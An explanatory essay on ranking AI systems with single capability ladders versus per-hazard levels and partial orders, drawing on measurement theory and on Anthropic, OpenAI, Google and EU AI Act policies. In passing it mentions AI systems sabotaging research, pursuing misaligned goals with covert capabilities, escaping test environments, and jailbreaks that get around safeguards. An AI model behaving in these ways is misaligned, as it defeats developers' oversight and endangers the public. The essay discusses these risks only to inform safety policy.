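# Ordinal tiers and partial orders for classifying AI capability and safety levels

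## Rankings, levels and partial orders

AI developers and regulators sort AI systems into levels to decide what precautions each system needs. Company policies require stronger safeguards for models that cross capability thresholds, and the European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to classes of risk. Levels also rank systems, since any two systems either share a level or one is higher than the other. Ranking them is awkward when they are dangerous in different ways, for example if one model gives unusual help to a person trying to make a biological weapon and another gives unusual help to a person breaking into computer networks.

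An analyst can handle such a pair in four main ways. The first is to place every system on a single ladder, and the second is to keep separate levels for each hazard. The third is to use a partial order, which ranks the pairs it can and leaves the rest unranked. The fourth is to estimate expected harm, which is the sum of probability times severity over the possible outcomes, in one unit such as deaths or money. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023), a review of earlier attempts to classify AI systems, makes a related distinction between a "Ladder", which sorts systems by the ethical risks they pose, and a "Matrix", which records several aspects at once, such as context, data input and decision model.

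### What a level measures

People who write about AI safety have used the word "level" for hazards, capabilities, risks and safeguards, and some disagreements about ranking come from mixing these up.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complained that AI researchers use the two words interchangeably, and gave an example in which the hazard is that a language model produces text with a bias that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf graded the risk from this hazard as "critical" in severity, because several people could suffer physical or mental injury, and "occasional" in likelihood, which means between one in a thousand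 and one in ten. If the likelihood fell a hundredfold, the risk would be much smaller even though the hazard was the same.

A capability is what a system can do in some domain, leaving aside safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, theft or accidents. Two copies of a model have the same capabilities, but a copy that only vetted laboratories can use poses less risk than one that anyone can download.

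The policies of the AI developer Anthropic show how one label can shift between these meanings. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) defined a series of capability thresholds that represented increasing potential risks and tied each "AI safety level" (ASL) to stricter requirements, so one number covered capability, risk and safeguards. By version 2.2 (2025), which Anthropic has since replaced, the ASL number referred only to safeguards, and capability thresholds were numbered separately for each hazard.

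The numbers of the capability thresholds did not always match those of the safety levels they required. CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, required the ASL-3 deployment and security standards. AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic, also required the ASL-3 security standard, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for CBRN-4, so the two thresholds numbered 4 did not correspond to the same level of security.

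It helps to distinguish capability levels, which grade what a system can do in one domain, from safety levels, which grade the safeguards around it. Neither measures risk on its own, because risk also depends on who has access to the system and what they are likely to do with it.

### Four kinds of scale

The conclusions a level supports depend on the kind of scale it belongs to. The usual vocabulary for kinds of scale comes from an argument in psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement", a word that covers several procedures of different strength, of which he distinguished four.

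| Scale | What the measurer can establish | Example | Changes to the numbers that lose nothing | A summary that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football players | Any one-to-one swap | Most common class |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Hardness of minerals | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Median |
| Interval | Equal differences | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean |
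| Ratio | Equal ratios | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Percentage comparison |

Each row of the table adds an ability to those above it, so someone who can establish equal ratios can also establish equal differences, order and sameness. The fourth column is the most important. Stevens argued that a statistic is appropriate only if it remains valid when one legitimate set of numbers is replaced by another. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length in inches and length in centimetres, which are equally legitimate.

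He also gave a practical test for interval scales. If a scale still does its job after someone squares or cubes all its values, it is not an interval scale. By this test, AI levels do not form an interval scale. A developer could rename levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 4, 9 and 16, and every rule of the form "at this level or above, apply these safeguards" would work as before. The levels are ordinal, so level 3 is above level 2, but the labels don't show whether the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the step from 1 to 2.

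An invented example shows the effect on averages. One developer has three models, all at level 1 for cyber attack. Another has two at level 0 and one at level 2. The means are 1 and about 0.67, so the first developer's models look more dangerous on average. Renaming the top level from 2 to 5 keeps the levels in the same order, but the means become 1 and about 1.67, which reverses the comparison although no model has changed. The medians are 1 and 0 under both sets of labels.

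Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal scores. He granted that this "illegal" practice often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps differ in size. Velleman and Wilkinson later objected, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, that users of his scheme had not answered the classical criticisms of it and were ignoring decades of progress in data analysis. That dispute is about which statistics an analyst may properly use when exploring data. It does not affect the arithmetic above, because the order of the levels cannot support a conclusion that reverses when someone renames them.

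A property ranked on an ordinal scale can later be measured on a ratio scale if people find a better procedure. The Mohs scale ranks the hardness of minerals by which materials scratch which, while the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods measure hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Whether anyone can find such a procedure for the dangers of AI systems is an open question, and the case for expected harm depends heavily on the answer.

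### Complete rankings and partial orders

The basic relation in any ranking of danger is "at least as dangerous as". Write X ≥ Y for "X is at least as dangerous as Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds the other comparisons from a relation of this form, and its definitions carry over from preference to danger without trouble:

- X is more dangerous than Y if X ≥ Y holds and Y ≥ X does not.
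- X and Y tie if both hold.
- X and Y are incomparable if neither holds.

A *complete ranking* has no incomparable pairs: for any X and Y, at least one of X ≥ Y and Y ≥ X holds. A *partial order* drops this requirement and keeps another, transitivity, by which X ≥ Y and Y ≥ Z together give X ≥ Z. (Mathematicians reserve "partial order" for orderings in which two different items never tie, and call the version with ties a preorder. For classifying AI systems the distinction does little work, since systems with identical grades can share a place.)

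A system's *profile* lists its level on each hazard. One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every hazard and higher on at least one. Dominance gives only a partial order, because it leaves two profiles unranked when each is higher than the other on some hazard. It depends only on the order of levels within each hazard, so any relabelling that Stevens would permit for an ordinal scale leaves it unchanged, even if the biology and cyber levels are relabelled differently.

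Dominance leaves many pairs of profiles unranked. With one hazard and three levels, every pair of levels has an order. With two hazards there are nine possible profiles, and 9 of the 36 pairs are unranked. With three hazards there are 27 profiles, and 162 of the 351 pairs (46 per cent) are unranked. These figures count every possible profile once. Actual systems may cluster in profiles that leave far fewer pairs unranked, especially if models that improve in one domain tend to improve in the others.

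### Four systems and three hazards

We can grade capability in three hazards, biology, cyber attack and autonomous action, from 0 (no meaningful help or ability) through 1 (some) to 2 (serious). With grades listed in that order, four invented systems are A (2,0,0), B (0,2,0), C (1,1,1) and D (2,2,1). A is the biology specialist and B is the cyber specialist from the opening question. C is moderately capable in all three hazards.

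D dominates the other three systems because it matches or exceeds each of them on every hazard and exceeds each on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another. A is above B in biology but below it in cyber attack. C is below A in biology but above it on the other two hazards, and C is below B in cyber attack but above it on the other two. In the diagram, a line running downward means that the upper system dominates the lower one.

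```
              D (2,2,1)
            /     |     \
           /      |      \
   A (2,0,0)  C (1,1,1)  B (0,2,0)
```

A complete ranking requires a rule for comparing the profiles. One simple rule, the worst-case rule, ranks each system by its highest level. Another ranks each system by the sum of its levels.

| System | Profile | Highest level | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2,0,0) | 2 | 2 |
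| B | (0,2,0) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (1,1,1) | 1 | 3 |
| D | (2,2,1) | 2 | 5 |

The worst-case rule, which compares highest levels, ranks A above C, while the sum ranks C above A. Both rules use the same twelve grades, so the disagreement comes entirely from the assumptions each rule adds. The worst-case rule assumes that a 2 in biology is equal to a 2 in cyber attack. The sum assumes this too, and also that every step on every hazard is the same size. If the top level is called 5 instead of 2, A scores 5 and C still scores 3, so the sum also ranks A above C.

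Neither rule puts D below another system, because raising a level can never lower the maximum or the sum. No rule with this property ranks a system below one that it dominates. The worst-case rule still loses information by ranking D equal to A and B, although D has their strongest capability and others besides.

Many other rankings also respect dominance. A regulator who ranked by biology first, and used cyber attack only to break ties, would get D, A, C, B. With D at the top, there are six ways to order A, B and C without ties and thirteen if ties are allowed, and the profiles alone give no reason to prefer one over another.

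Dominance orders only capabilities, so D could pose less risk than A if D's developer kept it under strict control and A's developer released it to everyone. When two profiles are incomparable, one system may still be worse than the other, but the hazard-by-hazard grades do not determine which.

### Ties, incomparable pairs and unknown orders

Three situations can all leave a classifier unable to put one system above another, and they call for different responses.

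Two systems tie when they rank equally. Two models with the profile (2,0,0) tie, although one may be somewhat stronger within its level because the grades are coarse. A and B are incomparable rather than tied, even though the highest level and the sum give them equal scores. If they were tied, raising any of A's levels would put it above B. But if A's cyber level rises from 0 to 1, its new profile, (2,1,0), dominates its old one and is still incomparable with B's (0,2,0), because B keeps its lead in cyber attack.

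The order of two systems is unknown when the evidence needed to compare them is missing. Suppose system E has level 2 in biology and level 0 in autonomy but has not yet been tested for cyber attack. Whatever the test shows, D dominates E, and C and E are incomparable. The comparison with B depends on the result: E would dominate B at cyber level 2, but the two would be incomparable at level 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. Some gaps can be closed in exactly one way, typically through more knowledge or reflection. Others can be closed in several ways, or cannot be closed at all because the options differ in respects that the person cannot compare with one another.

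Developers have rules for unknown grades. In version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic committed to treating a model as having passed a capability threshold if testing failed to show that it was sufficiently far below. The company had not yet set a threshold for cyber operations and promised continuing assessment instead. Assuming the higher grade when the actual one is unknown is a sensible precaution for a system like E, but it does not help with A and B, whose grades are all known.

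## The case for one ladder of levels

A developer with two models like A and B has to choose safeguards for both, even if no one can say which is more dangerous. With a single ladder, the developer makes that choice before either model exists, by defining a short series of levels, the criteria for each, and the precautions each requires. Evaluators can then place A and B without comparing biological capabilities with cyberattack capabilities, because whoever defined the levels has already done so.

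### What one ladder offers

The main attraction of a single ladder is that people can set the rule before they have much at stake in how it applies. A company that has spent heavily on a new model has strong reasons to find it safe enough to sell. Under a ladder, staff who want to release the model have to show that it falls below the level at which the precautions apply. That claim is narrower, and easier for an outsider to check, than a claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

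A ladder is also easy to explain. A minister or a board member can understand that a model has reached level 3 without knowing how evaluators test for help with pathogens. Anthropic's more recent approach can take much more reading. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than sixty pages on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. That chapter rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such a chapter tells a specialist far more than a level does, but few people will read two of them from different companies and work out which company is safer.

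If several developers use the same ladder, a regulator can ask each of them what level its model is and whether it has the safeguards for that level. Anthropic acknowledged this advantage after giving it up. In version 3.4 of its policy, which requires arguments about safety instead of levels, Anthropic conceded that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. The advantage depends on developers adopting the same definitions, so a ladder that one company writes for itself does not provide it.

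Mökander and colleagues proposed that a good classification of AI systems should be fit for purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. They compared the Ladder and the Matrix with a third model, the "Switch", which asks only whether something counts as an AI system, and concluded that each has strengths and weaknesses. The Switch is the simplest, but it puts a chess program in the same class as a model that can help design pathogens. The Matrix keeps details that a regulator may need, but four aspects with three values each give 81 combinations, and someone has to decide how to handle each one. The Ladder is a compromise that allows stricter rules for greater risks but needs only a handful of rules. Its stability is harder to judge in the abstract, but the history of two ladders, one for laboratories and one for Anthropic's models, gives some evidence.

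### Biosafety levels and the first AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its 2023 ladder loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for work with dangerous organisms. The table shows the usual American descriptions of those levels next to Anthropic's original definitions.

| Level | Biosafety level: typical organisms | AI Safety Level, 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 |
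| 2 | Cause disease of moderate severity, such as *Salmonella* | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, but the help is unreliable or no better than a search engine's |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines or textbooks, or low-level autonomous capabilities |
| 4 | Often fatal, usually with no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | Not yet defined, but expected to involve much greater potential for misuse and autonomy |

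Each biosafety level has its own equipment and working practices. Staff can do level 1 work on an open bench, while at level 4 they wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle the organisms inside sealed cabinets. Anthropic wanted the same arrangement for AI, with stricter security and deployment rules at each higher level.

The word "or" in the definition of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) made the ladder a complete ranking. A model could reach level 3 through misuse or autonomy, as under the worst-case rule. The definition therefore rested on the assumption that a certain amount of help with weapons called for the same precautions as a certain amount of autonomy.

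The third edition of the World Health Organization (WHO) *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2004) sorted organisms into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels, with a table relating the two. The manual told readers to base the choice of level on a risk assessment, but many mistook the table for a rule and thought any organism in group 3 had to go to a level 3 laboratory.

In the fourth edition (2020), the WHO dropped the fixed link, explaining that risk depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff as well as on the organism. For instance, looking for tuberculosis bacteria in a sputum sample under a microscope is less risky than growing them in culture. The WHO also considered cost, because a laboratory with little money may struggle to maintain heavy containment that its work does not need. The new manual sets core requirements for most work, heightened control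 measures that a laboratory selects after assessing its own risks, and maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

The WHO stopped setting safeguards directly from an organism's grade, though it still orders the safeguards themselves, with maximum containment stricter than the core requirements. In the terms used for AI systems, it stopped treating a hazard grade as a risk grade. A ladder of AI capabilities likewise falls short as a measure of risk, because it leaves out who has access to a model.

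### How Anthropic took its ladder apart

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy from September 2023 to July 2026. It made some changes to the ladder because ranking was difficult, and others because it was difficult to write detailed lists of tests and controls in advance. Only the difficulty with ranking counts against a single ladder in particular.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) limited the AI Safety Level (ASL) label to safeguards. Anthropic said it wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of "broad model categories". This is an objection to ranking, because a single grade for a whole model hides the fact that it can need strict controls for biology and ordinary ones for everything else.

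The same version corrected a mistake in the original ladder, which had put two capabilities that needed different precautions at the same level. Anthropic had treated the ability to replicate and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It now judged that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the ASL-3 standard, and it made the threshold a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation.

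In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained the change by saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". To write tests for "level 4", a developer has to decide which threshold in biology belongs with which threshold in automated research, and neither field provides a basis for that choice. Models may also reach one threshold long before the other.

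Critics saw this as a retreat. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define "warning sign evaluations" for the next level before training ASL-3 models, and questioned the value of a commitment that a company can withdraw without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company has a defined process for changing the policy. The criticism has force because the main benefit of a ladder is that it fixes rules in advance. But Anthropic could have kept that benefit without a ladder by promising to define the next set of tests for each hazard separately.

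Even after the label applied only to safeguards, one security level covered two threats that call for different defences. In version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, for reasons that depended on the hazard. For weapons, it worried about many people using a model without its safeguards, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (prompting that gets around them) than from theft. For automated research, it worried about sabotage by the AI system itself.

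Anthropic's objections to rigid lists also began with version 2.0 of the policy, which made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive. Instead of specifying tests in advance, it required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Version 3.0 (February 2026), a complete rewrite, keeps the ASLs to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future capabilities, Anthropic calls a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover.

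This objection applies equally to separate levels for each hazard, since a list of controls for biology alone can also go out of date. It also doesn't rule out a ladder, because a developer can attach a required argument to a level as easily as a required control. The current policy does something like this within one hazard. For models that help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, the argument must also cover well-resourced teams. The second standard is stricter, although neither sets a numerical threshold.

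Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of a coordination problem, which had little to do with classification. It argued that the overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not follow alone. A personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", though it noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The coordination problem is, if anything, a reason to want a common ladder, because developers could coordinate more easily if they agreed on the levels.

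Later versions have not brought the ladder back. Version 3.3 (May 2026) revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 (July 2026) revised the one for automated research. A developer crosses the automated research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale (computing power multiplied by efficiency gains), a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase. Anthropic said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

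Anthropic had already run into a similar difficulty with AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A level is hard to argue away only if people can tell whether a model has reached it. This difficulty weakens the best case for the ladder, but it doesn't favour the other approaches, because any threshold has the same problem.

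The current policy also contains thresholds that would be hard to put on a ladder of models. The one for misalignment in high-stakes settings depends partly on how far people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it in one company and not in another. The one for automated research can depend on a company's overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the company and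 the second is about a model.

Another revision may follow. Earlier in November, UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### The risk classes of the EU AI Act

The best-known ladder in AI law is in the European Union's AI Act (2024). The European Commission usually presents it as a pyramid with four layers. The top layer contains practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The second contains high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, for which providers have duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The third contains systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The bottom layer contains everything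 else and has few or no new duties.

The pyramid mostly ranks uses. A language model has no single place in it, because one company may build a hiring tool on the model and another may use it to write video game dialogue. Legislators therefore added a separate test for whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A model does so if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models that used less. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

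The two tests give an AI product a profile with two entries, one for its use and one for its underlying model. A hiring tool built on a small model is higher on use, while a game character built on a model with systemic risk is higher on model. Neither product dominates the other, and the Act does not rank them by danger. It doesn't need to, because each test imposes its own duties, some of which fall on different companies.

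Even the pyramid is only partly a ladder, because its high-risk and transparency layers overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, has the duties of both. The transparency layer is therefore a separate condition that a system may meet whether or not it is high risk, rather than a step below high risk.

### Perplexity as a single measure of progress

The AI Act's computing threshold uses one number as a stand-in for a model's capability. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman followed with a policy proposal, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported.

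OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these limits could rise over time. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To set the thresholds, the company favoured using perplexity, which it called "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

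Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0. OpenAI published scores on its main evaluation dataset, which it takes from its own internal code. The last column of the table converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

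| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known | 50 to 51% |

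The number ranks base models by how well they predict a particular set of text that developers kept out of the training data. Base models have been through pretraining (learning to predict a large body of text) but not the later training that turns them into assistants or reasoners. The number does not rank finished products, or directly measure how dangerous a model is or how good its safeguards are. It also does not show how models compare with people, although the limits OpenAI wants are relative to people. An IQ score shows where a person stands among other people who took the test, but OpenAI gave no perplexity score for humans in either text.

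Pachocki's best argument for a general measure is that developers do not know which capabilities will appear next. Ordinary tests go out of date. Most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and by GPT-4 models had largely mastered the benchmarks of GPT-2's time. Tests for particular hazards cover only those that someone has thought of. He expects new capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 and says developers may not be testing for them today. A limit based on perplexity would apply to those capabilities too. He wants developers to agree not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning.

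The most serious problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. During that time, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A ladder based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

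Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Because the formula averages over tokens, a score depends on how the model divides up the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to −300, but one divides it into 400 tokens and the other into 375. Their scores would be 0.75 and 0.80. Developers could remove this difference by averaging over characters, but they would still have to agree on the text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's head of AI had also said laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

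The choice of text can change the order of the models. Pachocki notes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. One model might predict code better while another predicts biology papers better, and a developer with both scores would again find that neither model dominates the other. OpenAI avoids this by reporting scores on a single dataset, so its complete ranking depends on that choice of dataset.

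Equal steps in perplexity also do not correspond to equal steps in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Pachocki expects progress to slow near that minimum, while smaller improvements correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Perplexity allows precise arithmetic as a measure of prediction, but it is at best ordinal as a measure of intelligence. An ordinal scale is enough for a rule such as "do not go below this score without better monitoring", but the score is hard to choose. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which values. According to PYMNTS, he did not propose a first limit or a date for one.

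Some observers still prefer perplexity to a threshold on computing power like the one in the AI Act. Mowshowitz quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, who was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone. The staff member's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A model trained by more efficient methods could stay below a limit on computing power and still reach a limit on perplexity.

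OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already sets thresholds for particular hazards, and a limit on perplexity could work alongside them as a general alarm. The limit could replace those thresholds only to the extent that dangerous capabilities rise together as models improve, since models with similar scores would then tend to need similar precautions. Otherwise, two models with the same perplexity could still be as different as A and B.

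## The case for separate levels for each hazard

A developer can avoid ranking model A against model B by grading biology and cyber hazards separately. Model A then needs strict safeguards against misuse in biology, and model B needs them against misuse in cyber attacks. The developer combines the grades only when a decision needs a single answer, such as how heavily to guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would take.

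### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Staff would grade each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once for the model without safeguards and once with them. Three rules then applied:

- If any grade without safeguards reached High, OpenAI would harden its security against theft of the model.
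- OpenAI could release the model only if every grade with safeguards was Medium or lower.
- OpenAI could develop the model further only if every grade with safeguards was High or lower.

The document gives no formula for an overall score, but each rule depends only on the model's highest grade, so the riskiest category determines how the model is handled. In one of OpenAI's invented examples, a new model reaches High in persuasion. OpenAI delays its release until safeguards lower the grade to Medium, and plans its security around those likely to steal the model, including foreign disinformation groups.

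OpenAI gave three reasons for separate categories. Capabilities in different domains may improve at different rates, so waiting for all of them to improve together would be unsafe. Specialists can design better tests for their own domain. And safeguards aimed at one hazard reduce the need for broader, more disruptive restrictions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the separate categories but dropped Low and Medium, which had played no part in actual decisions. It also cut the list to three categories, with these thresholds:

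| Category | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention | Stronger security, and misuse safeguards before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
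| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Stronger security |

At Critical, the instruction is the same in every category: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

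An assessment begins with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If it decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a second report on the ways severe harm could happen and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

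The precautions OpenAI requires at the High level differ by category. A model that reaches High only in self-improvement needs stronger security but no new safeguards against malicious users. The labels do have a general meaning across categories, since High capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm and Critical ones create a new kind of threat. But OpenAI has no test for whether helping a novice make a known pathogen is as dangerous as giving every researcher an assistant, and its rules can be applied without one.

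### Astra and the rewrite of the framework

In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level.

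OpenAI said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model got that far. In May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, the company said it was rewriting the document because it no longer fitted the systems it was building, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No new version seems to have appeared by late November, so the April 2025 thresholds are apparently still the latest.

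However, OpenAI has described changes in practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave.

One of the new controls depends on a general comparison between models. Constantin reported that OpenAI now requires closer monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent extra computing, for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A single scale with one threshold makes sense for containment, because a model that escapes its test environment could cause several kinds of harm. Separate levels have a clearer advantage for safeguards against misuse. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Carbon,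 Google’s new AI model* that Google first offered the model only to selected cyber defence companies. This vetting addresses cyber misuse, and a company mainly worried about biological misuse would choose quite different customers.

### Google's Critical Capability Levels

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need for each. It calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level. For each Critical Capability Level, Google recommends how securely to protect the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND in which higher levels protect against stronger attackers.

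| Critical Capability Level | Meaning | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
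| Machine learning research, acceleration level 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Machine learning research, automation level 1 | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

All five thresholds are "level 1", but Google recommends three different levels of security for them. Three of the thresholds share security level 2+, each for a different reason. In CBRN, the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to carry out the most advanced thefts. In cyber attack, defenders can use AI too, and society can adapt after a theft. Manipulation causes harm more slowly, which leaves time for social defences. If new evidence undermined one of these reasons, Google could change that recommendation without changing the other two.

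Security grades for different hazards can also be merged without ranking the hazards. A model that reached both the cyber threshold and the one for accelerating research would have a single set of weights to protect, so Google would apply level 3, the stricter of the two recommendations. Because level 3 builds on level 2+, this worst-case rule for safeguards does not require deciding whether cyber attacks are worse than faster AI research.

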